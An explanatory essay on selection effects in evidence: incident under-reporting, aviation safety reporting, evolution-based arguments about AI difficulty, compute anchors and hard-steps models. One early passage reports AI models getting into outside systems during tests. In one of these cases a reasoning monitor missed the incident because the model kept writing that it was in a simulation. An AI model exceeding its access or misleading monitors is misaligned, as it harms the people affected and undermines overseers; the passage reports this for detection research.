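Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the unexplained part of severity, $\Phi(c)$ is the share of incidents recorded, and $\phi(c)$ is the height of the normal curve at $c$. Suppose $\sigma$ is 10 points on a severity scale and $\rho$ is 0.5. The average is then about 1 point too high if 90% of incidents are recorded, 4 points too high if half are, and almost 9 points too high if 10% are.

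To estimate $\rho$, the analyst needs some information about the cases that were left out. A variable that affects whether a case gets recorded but not its severity also helps greatly. An example is a reporting law that applies in one state but not in its neighbour. A regulator with a register of every hospital that uses an AI tool could try to estimate $\rho$ even if only some hospitals reported their errors. This is much harder with a public incident database, because there is no list of the events missing from it.

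### Planting failures to test the search

The most direct way to measure detection is to plant failures and see how many reviewers find. Suppose a company hides 200 artificial failures among its transcripts and its reviewers find 150 of them, or 75%. If they also find 30 real failures, the transcripts probably contain about 40 real failures in total. This works only if the planted failures are as hard to find as the real ones.

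Anthropic ran a search that can serve as a rough test of this kind, with known incidents in place of planted ones. It had first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had got into outside systems, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. After finding that one, it searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Anthropic's model Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

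Finding four out of four rules out only detection rates below about 47% at the usual 95% level. The search also found no new incidents. Even if it detected only half of such incidents, it would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one if there had been five more. So there were probably few others of the same type in those files.

The result is weaker evidence about other types of failure. All four known incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, and the company already knew what they looked like. It also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. These would have caught most of the incidents but missed the one the company considered most worrying, which involved Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and this led the monitor to treat the incident as having no real stakes. A detection rate measured on clumsy failures would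 therefore overstate how often reviewers catch failures in which the model's reasoning misleads them.

### What confidential reporting did for aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after misunderstanding the same kind of instruction. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

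The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report a mistake or a dangerous situation in confidence, and NASA removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. Giving the job to NASA separated the people who collect the reports from those who punish pilots.

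This brought in near misses that only the crew knew about. The count was still biased, because a pilot who thinks a controller noticed a mistake has more reason to seek protection than one who thinks nobody saw. NASA warns against using the number of reports to judge how common a problem is. The reports are most useful for showing how things go wrong, as the United crew's experience could have done for TWA.

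The AI Incident Database reports that aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and attributes this partly to the industry's practice of examining its own failures. Better engines, navigation and training also contributed, so the fall doesn't show how much confidential reporting would improve AI safety.

A similar system for AI could protect engineers from their employers and regulators when they report a failure. But the offer attracts pilots because they could otherwise lose their licences, and most AI staff don't face that threat. They may worry more about losing their jobs or shares, or about breaching a confidentiality agreement, and a regulator can't waive those consequences. Pilots also usually know when they have nearly hit a mountain, whereas the staff at AISI learned what their agents had done only when an alarm went off.

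In aviation, flight recorders keep data whether or not the crew reports anything, and official investigators can demand evidence after a crash. AI companies can keep transcripts, which are in some ways more detailed than flight recorder data, but outsiders see them only if the company agrees. Mission Local reports that OpenAI let outside researchers examine activity around the Hugging Face attack over the 18 days starting on 26 June, although the company had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

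## Does human evolution show that intelligence is easy to build?

An AI company could disclose the failures missing from the public record, but no comparable record exists for evolution. Life may have begun on many planets without ever becoming intelligent, but the only living planet people know of is the one where they evolved. Some well-known arguments about AI use this single success as evidence that engineers can create intelligence too.

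The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, compared building an intelligent machine to building an aircraft. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people flew, and within a few decades of the first aeroplanes engineers had far surpassed them. Moravec thought that AI mainly lacked computing power. He estimated that the computers of the time were about a million times too slow to match a human nervous system, and that engineers could close the gap in ten years. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), from the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objects that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power.

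The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the argument in two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution could do that, people can probably do it too within centuries. Evolution works without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to work much faster. Chalmers anticipated the objection that evolution had needed "an enormous amount of luck", so he changed the first premise to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", which anyone who believes in such luck would have to deny. He found the new premise plausible, but it is unclear how anybody on Earth could tell whether it is true.

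### Two arguments from one fact

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two arguments that people often run together. Both start from the same premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was not extremely hard for evolution.

The "argument from problem difficulty" next claims that if the task was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers, and that in that case they will probably complete it before long. This version doesn't specify how they will do it.

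The more specific "argument from evolutionary algorithms" holds that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of evolution, with programs that vary and compete in place of animals. If human-level intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve the first time, repeating the process should produce it again.

The first argument's step from evolution to engineers needs independent support. Engineers have done things that evolution has not. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. But if we assume that engineers could soon solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution, the argument becomes pointless, because it would not matter whether intelligence was one of those problems.

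The second argument depends on how much computation evolution did, which can be estimated. Both arguments also depend on premise 2, the premise that the observation selection effect affects.

### Every civilisation finds a success

Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human intelligence, and most planets with life produce intelligent species. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one planet with life in $10^{1000}$ produces an intelligent species. Every civilisation in either scenario will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet.

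Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to navigate. People could have evolved on a planet where no animal had sonar, so finding it on Earth is evidence about how often it evolves. Suppose it evolves either on all planets with observers like us or on only 1% of them. Finding it here then shifts the odds by a factor of 100 toward the first hypothesis. Finding intelligence here does not produce the same shift, because any planet where people evolved would have it.

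SSA, the rule that one should reason as if one were a random member of one's reference class, gives this result exactly if the class contains only evolved intelligent beings. All of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, so both likelihoods are 1 and the odds do not change.

This holds only if the universe is large enough for intelligence to appear somewhere in both scenarios. In the hard scenario, even $10^{26}$ planets with life would have only a 1 in $10^{974}$ chance of producing intelligence, so anyone who takes that scenario seriously must also believe that the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see. Many cosmologists consider an infinite universe possible, so this requirement does not rule out the hard scenario.

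Under SIA, the rule to favour hypotheses with more observers like oneself, human existence alone is decisive evidence for easy evolution. Easy evolution yields $10^{1000}$ times as many civilisations as hard evolution, so if the two scenarios start equally probable, the odds become $10^{1000}$ to 1 for easy evolution. If biologists then found evidence that favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, the odds would still be $10^{976}$ to 1 for easy evolution.

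Critics say this argument reaches its conclusion too easily, because almost no fossil or experiment could change the answer. Shulman calls it "almost an a priori argument", and it has the same form as the presumptuous philosopher's bet. Under SIA, anyone who starts with any positive probability that infinitely many observers like us exist must become certain of it. Defenders of SIA who accept these results elsewhere can accept them here too, but the evolutionary argument will not persuade anyone who rejects SIA because of them.

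SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution either. It counts observers in our situation, on a planet where intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear. If intelligence usually appeared within a few million years, few civilisations would have a history like ours. Also, if advanced civilisations can run conscious simulations of people like us, the simulated people could far outnumber those who evolved. The number of observers in our situation would then depend mostly on how much of the universe's resources these civilisations use for simulations. Once civilisations are common enough to claim most of those resources, making them more common adds few observers. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per planetary system, but nowhere near as rare as one planet in $10^{1000}$.

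SIA also suggests that civilisations at our stage rarely become visible across space. Nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations, so something must usually stop lifeless matter from developing into a civilisation that others can see from afar. Robin Hanson named this barrier the "Great Filter". It could lie behind us, if intelligence rarely evolves, or ahead of us, if civilisations usually destroy themselves or cannot travel between the stars. SIA favours a barrier ahead, because many more civilisations would then reach our stage. Suppose someone gives a late barrier a probability of only 0.1%, and it would allow a million times as many civilisations like ours as an early one. SIA changes the odds from 999 to 1 against a late barrier to about 1,000 to 1 in favour. The barrier need not be a disaster, since older civilisations might forbid visible activity near newcomers. Katja Grace has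 argued that advanced AI would help a civilisation to cross space, so this reasoning should also make us doubt that such powerful AI is possible. Shulman and Bostrom think the point about simulations arguably overrides Grace's conclusion, because if we are in a simulation, the empty sky we see may not be real.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Those who reject SIA need evidence that would look different if intelligence were hard to evolve. Some of this evidence comes from animals that are not our ancestors. Humans could not exist unless their ancestors had developed whatever human intelligence requires, but they could still exist if octopuses had stayed as simple as clams.

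The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, and earthworms also descend from it. Octopuses nevertheless developed large brains, good memories and the ability to use tools. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster inside a corked fishbowl. After probing the bowl and retreating to its lair several times, the octopus wraps three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls the cork out.

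Crows and humans last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago, and elephants and humans about 100 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. According to Moravec, elephants whose owners had hung bells on them stuffed the bells with mud to steal bananas at night.

These are cases of *convergent evolution*, in which separate lineages independently develop the same ability. *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition* compares 35 traits across 17 animal lineages and finds complex brains and cognition in only three: vertebrates, cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) and euarthropods (which include insects, spiders and crabs). Each acquired the most important traits independently. Good eyes were especially important, because processing detailed images greatly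 increased the demands on the brain.

One of the three lineages had to be on that list because it is ours. Excluding it leaves two successes among the other 16. If each lineage had a one in ten chance of developing a complex brain, the probability of two successes in 16 would be about 27%. If the chance were one in a million, the probability would be about 1 in 8 billion. The evidence therefore favours the higher chance by more than two billion to one, and this result requires no assumption about observers.

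The calculation assumes the lineages are independent, which is not entirely true. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the common ancestor of octopuses and humans already had a nervous system. By their account, nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, so that step could have been arbitrarily improbable. The ancestor may also have had some less obvious feature that all later intelligence depended on. Similarly, human, octopus and fly eyes are built very differently, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the three groups inherited from a common ancestor.

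The lineages also evolved on the same planet, and its geology or place in the Solar System could have been unusually favourable to all of them. A single event could also have helped several at once. For example, if the asteroid impact 66 million years ago cleared the way for larger brains on land, crows and elephants may have benefited from it as much as humans did, in which case they would not be separate evidence that such brains evolve easily.

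It is also unclear whether crow or octopus intelligence could ever develop into something like ours. Shulman and Bostrom compare such intelligence to a chess program, which can beat any human at chess but is of little use for anything else. If an octopus's brain works on principles that cannot be extended much further, we can learn little from its evolution about how hard it is to produce a human mind.

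No other animal has reached human-level intelligence, but this may not show that the final step is hard, because the first species to develop technology may prevent others from following. Humans have taken over the role of dominant tool-user and have outlived all their closest relatives. If this is typical, most civilisations will be alone on their planets even if the step from a crow's abilities to a human's is easy.

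Shulman's slides list three possibilities that remain after this evidence. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from worm-like ancestors, there may be a very improbable step between crows and humans, or the early nervous system may by luck have been unusually easy to extend. If evolution depended on a lucky nervous system design, engineers might have trouble building intelligence unless they could copy that design from living animals or find another that worked. Luck with geology would not be an obstacle for engineers who already have computers.

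### How much computing did evolution do?

The argument from evolutionary algorithms needs a number. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of nervous systems in one year. They start with $10^{19}$ insects and give each of them $10^5$ neurons, as many as a fruit fly has. That makes $10^{24}$ neurons, and they multiply by ten to allow for all other animals. The simulation must run a billion times faster than life did. A detailed model of a neuron needs up to about $10^{10}$ arithmetic operations for each second of simulated time, so the highest estimate is

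$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times 10^{10} = 10^{44}$$

operations per second. They give the full range as $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$. The cheapest method they mention, which models groups of neurons together at about one operation per neuron per second, would actually give $10^{34}$ for the lower end.

The fastest supercomputer at the time performed $10^{16}$ operations per second. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years, or about $10^{15}$ times faster in a century. A century of improvement at that rate would bring the supercomputer to about $10^{31}$ operations per second, still short of $10^{34}$.

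Engineers could avoid much of the work that evolution did. They do not have to evolve a metabolism or an immune system, and they can reward intelligence directly. Natural selection often works against intelligence because large brains use energy and take time to mature. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether these savings would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they doubted that the argument from evolution would succeed.

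A similar number later appeared in one of the most influential AI forecasts, Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). It modeled when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra warned that its numbers were still "very much in flux". The model used six biology-based guesses about the computing required, called "anchors". The largest was the "evolution anchor", the total computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, explain the calculation. Multiplying $10^{16}$ seconds by $10^{21}$ animals alive at a time and by $10^4$ operations per second for each animal, the figure for a nematode worm, gives $10^{41}$ operations. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra gave this anchor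 a weight of only 10%.

Cotra's figure is a total number of operations, while Shulman and Bostrom's is a speed. A year has about $3 \times 10^7$ seconds, so computing for a year at the speeds in their range gives totals between about $10^{38.5}$ and $10^{51.5}$. With the corrected lower end of $10^{34}$ operations per second, the smallest total is about $10^{41.5}$, close to Cotra's. These two totals agree because both come from multiplying roughly $10^{25}$ operations per second by roughly a billion years.

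Ahuja and Schmidt describe the evolution anchor as a "soft upper bound". If human methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, engineers should need no more computing than evolution did. This assumes that evolution would usually succeed with $10^{41}$ operations, but Ege Erdil (2022) pointed out in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* that evolution may have failed on most planets. If the chance of success on a planet is $p$, simulating one planet after another would take $1/p$ attempts on average, for a total of $10^{41}/p$ operations. In the hard scenario, this is $10^{1041}$ operations.

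However, repeating the same stretch of history is a slow way to search. In a reply to Erdil, John Schulman noted that one long computation usually achieves much more than many short ones of the same total length. Erdil then calculated the difference by assuming that evolution had to pass through several *hard steps*, necessary transitions that each take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. With $N$ such steps, the chance of completing them all within a time $T$ grows roughly as $T^N$. With ten steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, while doubling the number of planets only doubles the expected number of successes.

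Erdil took a success rate of about one planet in $10^{20}$ from Hanson's work on how far apart expanding civilisations are likely to be. To make success likely on a single planet, its history would have to be longer by a factor of about $10^{20/N}$:

| Number of hard steps | Extra time needed | Evolution anchor after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{20}$ times | $10^{61}$ |
| 3 | $10^{6.7}$ times | $10^{47.7}$ |
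| 6 | $10^{3.3}$ times | $10^{44.3}$ |
| 10 | 100 times | $10^{43}$ |

Ahuja and Schmidt estimate the correction at up to a factor of a million. But there could be no correction at all if the abilities that matter for AI all developed in the past 10 million years, which is probably too short a period to contain a hard step.

The formula works only if the steps are about equally hard. If nine of ten steps were only slightly hard and the tenth accounted for almost all of the improbability, the correction would be close to $10^{20}$ again, because a longer history would mostly be spent waiting for that one step. The success rate is also uncertain. Erdil notes that it could be arbitrarily low in an infinite universe, and then no formula of this kind gives a firm limit. Engineers may still need far less than $10^{41}$, but we can't be sure from evolution's success on Earth that this much is enough.

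### AI without a second evolution

Engineers have since built capable AI systems without repeating evolution. They train large neural networks on human writing and other data, and calculate how to adjust each connection instead of waiting for useful mutations. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives figures for comparing these training runs with Cotra's anchors. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ operations to train in 2020. Since then, the computing used in leading runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year, and better methods have made each operation about three times as effective every year.

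| | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 in 2020 | $10^{23}$ |
| A leading training run in 2026, at this rate of growth | $2 \times 10^{26}$ |
| What the 2026 run would have needed with 2020 methods | about $10^{29}$ |
| Cotra's estimate based on one human brain up to age 32 | $10^{28}$ |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | $10^{41}$ |

The anchor is about 500 trillion times the size of a 2026 training run. Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 methods, so the fairer comparison is with $10^{29}$, but the anchor is still about a trillion times larger. Alexander wrote that by February 2026, AI systems could do most tasks that take a person seconds and many that take hours, and were close to managing a full day's work. These systems needed far less computing than evolution used. The comparison cannot show how much more computing the remaining human abilities will take.

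The success of AI research also avoids the selection effect that weakened the evolutionary argument, because researchers would still have existed to observe a failure. It is therefore ordinary evidence that intelligence is not too difficult for engineers to build, and it doesn't depend on a choice between SSA and SIA. Premise 2 mattered most when nobody had built such systems and people had to infer the difficulty from evolution.

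But the success of AI doesn't prove that premise 2 was true. Modern AI systems learn from billions of pages written by people, so they start from the products of evolved minds. A student who learns calculus from a textbook in a year has not shown that calculus was easy to discover. Similarly, a training run of $10^{26}$ operations is evidence of what engineers can do with the results of human thought, but much weaker evidence of what a blind search would need to produce intelligence from nothing.

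Forecasters have largely stopped using evolution to estimate the computing AI will need. Alexander finds that Cotra's forecast, centred on the 2050s, barely changes if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, which is based on the human brain. He blames its late date mainly on her assumption that methods would improve by about 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) replies that estimating the computing needed was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) instead describes a model that estimates the computing needed from measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete.

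Evolution can still prove that an ability is possible. If people have an ability that AI lacks, some physical system can have it, and observation selection doesn't weaken that conclusion because one example is enough. We still don't know how often living planets produce intelligence, and AI research can answer only part of that question. The success of artificial networks makes it somewhat less likely that designs for intelligence are extraordinarily rare. But the least probable events in our history may have been the origin of life or of complex cells, which AI engineers haven't had to repeat.

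## What does the timing of evolution reveal about its difficulty?

Nobody can rerun evolution on Earth to see how often it produces intelligence, but rocks and fossils record roughly when the main changes in our evolutionary history happened. In 1983, the cosmologist Brandon Carter used such dates to argue that intelligent life is rare.

### Carter's coincidence

Humans appeared when the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old. Carter expected the Sun to burn steadily for about 10 billion years, so evolution had used nearly half of the time available. He found this odd because the pace of evolution depends on biology and the lifetime of a star depends on nuclear physics. Evolution might have needed ten million years to produce intelligence, or ten trillion, and there is no obvious reason for the time it needed to be close to the Sun's lifetime.

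*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) describes the three possibilities Carter compared for the expected time intelligence takes to evolve. The expected time is the average time it would take on a planet like ours if the planet stayed habitable for ever.

- If the expected time is much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, intelligence should have appeared early. Carter found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay.
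- If the two times are about equal, our date is no surprise, but their being equal is a coincidence.
- If the expected time is much longer, most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence appears. On the few where it does appear, it has to do so before time runs out, so its observers will probably find that it took a large part of their star's lifetime.

Carter chose the third possibility, but the date alone is strong evidence only against the first. Suppose intelligence depends on a single chance event, and the Earth stays habitable for 5.6 billion years, which is closer to current estimates. Among planets where the event happens in time, a date like ours is 16 times as likely if the expected time is enormous as it is if the expected time is 1 billion years. The ratio is about 600 million billion if the expected time is 100 million years, but only 1.6 if it is 4.5 billion years. Carter's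 preference for the third possibility over the second therefore depends almost entirely on the judgement that the timescales of biology and astronomy were unlikely to match to begin with.

### Five locks in an hour

In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter supposed that evolution had to pass through several hard steps in order, each "against the odds within the allowed time".

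Let $\lambda_1$ be the chance per billion years of completing the first step. If the step is hard, the chance of completing it by time $t$ is close to $\lambda_1 t$. The second step can start only when the first is done. If the first happens at time $s$, the second has $t-s$ left, so the chance of completing both is

$$\int_0^t \lambda_1\lambda_2\,(t-s)\,ds = \frac{\lambda_1\lambda_2\,t^2}{2}$$

Every further step adds another factor of $t$, so for $n$ steps the chance is

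$$\frac{\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_n\,t^n}{n!}$$

To describe only the planets that finish within their habitable time $T$, divide this by the same expression with $T$ in place of $t$. The rates cancel, and the chance that a successful planet has finished by time $t$ is

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

The difficulty of the steps doesn't affect when successful planets finish, as long as every step is hard. The dates of the steps behave like $n$ points placed at random on a line of length $T$. The points leave $n+1$ gaps, counting the one after the last step, and each gap has an average length of $T/(n+1)$.

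Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, gives an example that makes this easier to believe. You have one hour to open five locks, one after another, by trying combinations at random. The locks have from one to five dials, with ten numbers on each dial. You will nearly always fail, but about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and Hanson gives the average times for those attempts:

| Dials | Usual time to open | Average time in successful attempts |
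|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 | 100 hours | 14 minutes |

The first lock is easy, so it takes its usual time. The fifth lock is ten times as hard as the fourth, but timing them would not reveal the difference, because neither is likely to open in the time available, and if one does, it is about equally likely to do so at any moment. When all the locks open in time, another 14 minutes are left at the end on average.

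These are averages, and single attempts vary a lot. Hanson calculates that the standard deviation of the time each hard lock takes is at least 76% of the average.

### How many hard steps?

The Sun is slowly growing brighter and will probably make the Earth unfit for complex life long before it burns out. Suppose the Earth is habitable for 5.6 billion years, with 1.1 billion still to come. If we appeared soon after the last hard step, the time left should be about as long as the average gap between hard steps. About five such gaps fit into 5.6 billion years, which suggests four hard steps.

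This is a loose estimate. The share of successful planets that finish at least as early as Earth did is $(4.5/5.6)^n$, and the likelihood of finishing when Earth did is proportional to $n(4.5/5.6)^{n-1}$.

| Hard steps | Average time left (billion years) | Share finishing at least as early as we did | Likelihood of our date, compared with one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 65% | 1.6 |
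| 4 | 1.1 | 42% | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 22% | 1.9 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 7% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1% | 0.3 |

Four steps fit well, but they make the date at which we evolved only about twice as likely as one step or twelve would. The best-fitting number also depends on how long the Earth will remain habitable. In some models, complex life can survive for another 1.9 billion years, which would point to two or three steps. Carter thought about 5 billion years were left, and at first proposed only one or two steps: the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain.

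Hanson instead tried to count the hard steps from the fossil record. He estimated that there were seven to nine, with a typical gap of 0.3 billion years, and predicted that the Earth would remain habitable for about another 0.3 billion years. Current forecasts are several times longer, but they don't refute him, since with eight hard steps, 17% of the planets that completed them all would still have at least 1.1 billion habitable years left.

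Other researchers have proposed many lists of hard steps. Mills and colleagues find that the most popular candidates are the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), of animals and of humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the shortest is at least 0.5 billion. This spacing is more regular than one would expect from the model. With five hard steps, all four gaps would be at least 0.5 billion years long on only about 11% of successful planets. Some researchers have required hard steps to be evenly spaced, so the evenness may partly reflect how they chose the candidates.

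### How long should each step have taken?

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues picked four steps in advance: the origins of life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They then used the dates of these steps to estimate how long each one should be expected to take.

They had to start with some belief about the expected times. They gave equal probability to every tenfold range, from the few minutes that a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide up to $10^{10}$ billion years. Then they calculated how likely intelligence was to appear before the Earth became uninhabitable. The table gives the probability that this chance is better than 1%, before and after taking the dates into account:

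| Steps in the model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% | 0.22% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% |

In the three-step model, they ended up with a 94% probability that the chance is below one in a trillion.

The dates are strong evidence against short expected times. A step that took a billion years is unlikely to have an expected time of a million. But once the expected time is far longer than the Earth's habitable life, making it even longer has almost no effect on how well it fits the dates. A trillion years fits as well as a trillion trillion, just as the two hardest locks can't be told apart by stopwatch. How improbable intelligence looks therefore depends heavily on the longest expected times one considers at the start. In the three-step model, one would have to rule out in advance any expected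 time above about 6 billion years to get even odds that intelligence had a better than 10% chance of evolving.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that would be unreasonable, because a step might need a rare combination of changes. If a step needs 40 features to be right at once, and each has two possible states, only about one combination in a trillion will work.

Their result also depends on how one treats the fact that we exist. They divide the likelihood of the dates by the chance that all the steps happen in time, which takes our existence for granted. Thomas rejected the same move in the case of supervolcanoes. In a very large universe, though, SSA with a narrow reference class supports the division and SIA cancels it, as in the evolutionary argument for AI. For a single step with expected time $\beta$, in billions of years, the likelihood under SIA is proportional to

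$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,e^{-4.5/\beta}$$

This is largest when $\beta$ is 4.5 and shrinks towards zero as $\beta$ grows. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues confirm that SIA rules out extremely slow rates in their model. They don't adopt SIA, but anyone who does should reject their conclusion and Carter's.

A typical red dwarf, a small and dim star, lasts about a trillion years, or 200 times as long as the Earth's habitable period. Under the model, a planet that stayed habitable for all of that time would be $200^2$, or 40,000, times as likely as the Earth to produce intelligence if there are two hard steps, and 1.6 billion times as likely if there are four. If we are typical observers, it is then strange that we live near a star like the Sun. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that something must make planets of red dwarfs at least 10,000 times less suitable, and they expect climate models to show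 it. This reasoning depends on counting observers who have yet to be born, since the universe is less than 14 billion years old and every red dwarf is still early in its life. Brewer and colleagues likewise conclude that life around such stars may be uncommon, but that it could continue far into the future.

### Did life begin easily?

Carter's argument could explain why life seems to have started quickly on Earth. If intelligence needs billions of years to evolve after life begins, observers can exist only on planets where life began early, so they would find an early start even if life hardly ever starts. Many people may therefore be wrong to infer from the early start that life starts readily wherever conditions allow.

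Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, estimated how much evidence life's early start provides after allowing for this selection effect. If life starts easily, it was almost certain to appear by the date of its first traces. If life is very improbable, it could have appeared at any time that still left enough time for us to evolve. The likelihood ratio is therefore the length of that period divided by the time life actually took. On optimistic assumptions, life appeared within 0.2 billion years of a possible 3 billion, so the ratio is 15 to 1 in favour of life starting easily. On conservative assumptions, it took up to 0.8 billion years of a possible 0.9 billion, and the ratio is only 1.1 to 1.

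They also showed how much the answer depends on prior beliefs, using the optimistic dates each time. Someone who assumes that all rates of origin are equally likely will conclude that life starts easily, while someone who assumes this of all expected waiting times will conclude that it is rare. Both conclusions mostly repeat the starting assumption. Giving equal weight to each tenfold range of rates, within limits they chose, leaves a probability of about 12% that the expected wait is longer than a billion years.

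Spiegel and Turner had to assume how long intelligence takes to evolve. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treated that as unknown too. He compared two extremes, in which life starts either very quickly or hardly ever, and found the smallest ratio that any speed of later evolution could give. If $T$ is the Earth's habitable lifetime and $t$ is the time by which life had left its first evidence, then for an early enough start the minimum is

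$$\frac{T}{2t}$$

Undisputed microfossils from about 3.5 billion years ago give a ratio of 2.8 to 1 in favour of life starting quickly. Disputed chemical traces from 4.1 billion years ago give 8.7 to 1. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) uses a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago, 200 million years after the oceans formed. This raises the ratio to 13 to 1, above the conventional threshold of 10 for "strong" evidence.

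The figure of 13 combines two effects. If life and intelligence were both hard steps, and intelligence took 4.4 billion years from the first oceans, life was equally likely to have started at any time in between. The chance that it started in the first 0.2 billion years is about 1 in 22, so the early start favours easy life by 22 to 1. But if life was easy, there was only one hard step, and our late arrival favours two hard steps over one by about 1.7 to 1. Dividing 22 by 1.7 gives 13.

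Kipping's ratio doesn't depend on prior beliefs, but the final odds do. Someone who started at even odds should now be 93% confident that life starts quickly. Someone who had thought it a million to one against should still think it about 77,000 to one against. Brewer and colleagues agree that the early start does not rule out pessimistic possibilities. Kipping adds that the new date may not stand up to scrutiny, and that planets with conditions like the early Earth's could be rare. The later steps look no easier on his analysis, which gives odds of about 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely emerge again if the Earth's history were rerun.

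Discovering a second, independent origin of life, for example on Mars, would be much stronger evidence about how hard that step is than a better date for the first. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that one independent repeat of a step would rule out extremely long expected times for it. Multicellular life is thought to have evolved more than 40 times, so hardly anyone considers multicellularity in general a hard step.

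### A planet that was not ready

The calculations so far mostly assume that once one step was complete, the next had the same chance of happening in every year. Mills and colleagues, who include two specialists in the Earth's history, think this was Carter's mistake, because geologists can see reasons for a long delay that he could not.

Their main example is oxygen. The early atmosphere had almost none. Oxygen began to build up between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, about halfway through the Earth's history, and reached roughly its present level only about 400 million years ago. Eukaryotes and animals need some oxygen, and people need more than half of today's level, so humans could not have survived for long at any time in the first 91% of the Earth's history. Intelligence took about 0.4 billion years to evolve if we count from when the air became breathable, compared with 4.5 billion if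 we count from the Earth's formation.

This leaves less room for hard steps towards the end. Suppose the period in which humans could live began 0.4 billion years ago and ends 1.1 billion years from now. If one hard step had to happen within it, 27% of successful planets would finish as early as we did. With two steps the figure is 7%, and with four it is 0.5%.

Mills and colleagues also question whether the candidate steps happened only once, which is the usual reason for thinking them improbable. Other lineages may have made the same change and then died out, in which case it would seem unique only because of survivorship bias. For example, the ancestors of plants acquired their light-harvesting structures from bacteria more than a billion years ago, and an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar about 100 million years ago. Biologists long treated the first event as unique. Only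 three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out in the distant past, nobody could tell that the change had happened twice.

An evolutionary step can also prevent itself from happening again. The first organisms to take it may take over the available food and space, so latecomers cannot get established. They or their descendants may also destroy the conditions that made the step possible, as photosynthetic organisms did when they added oxygen to the air and ended the chemical environment in which life began.

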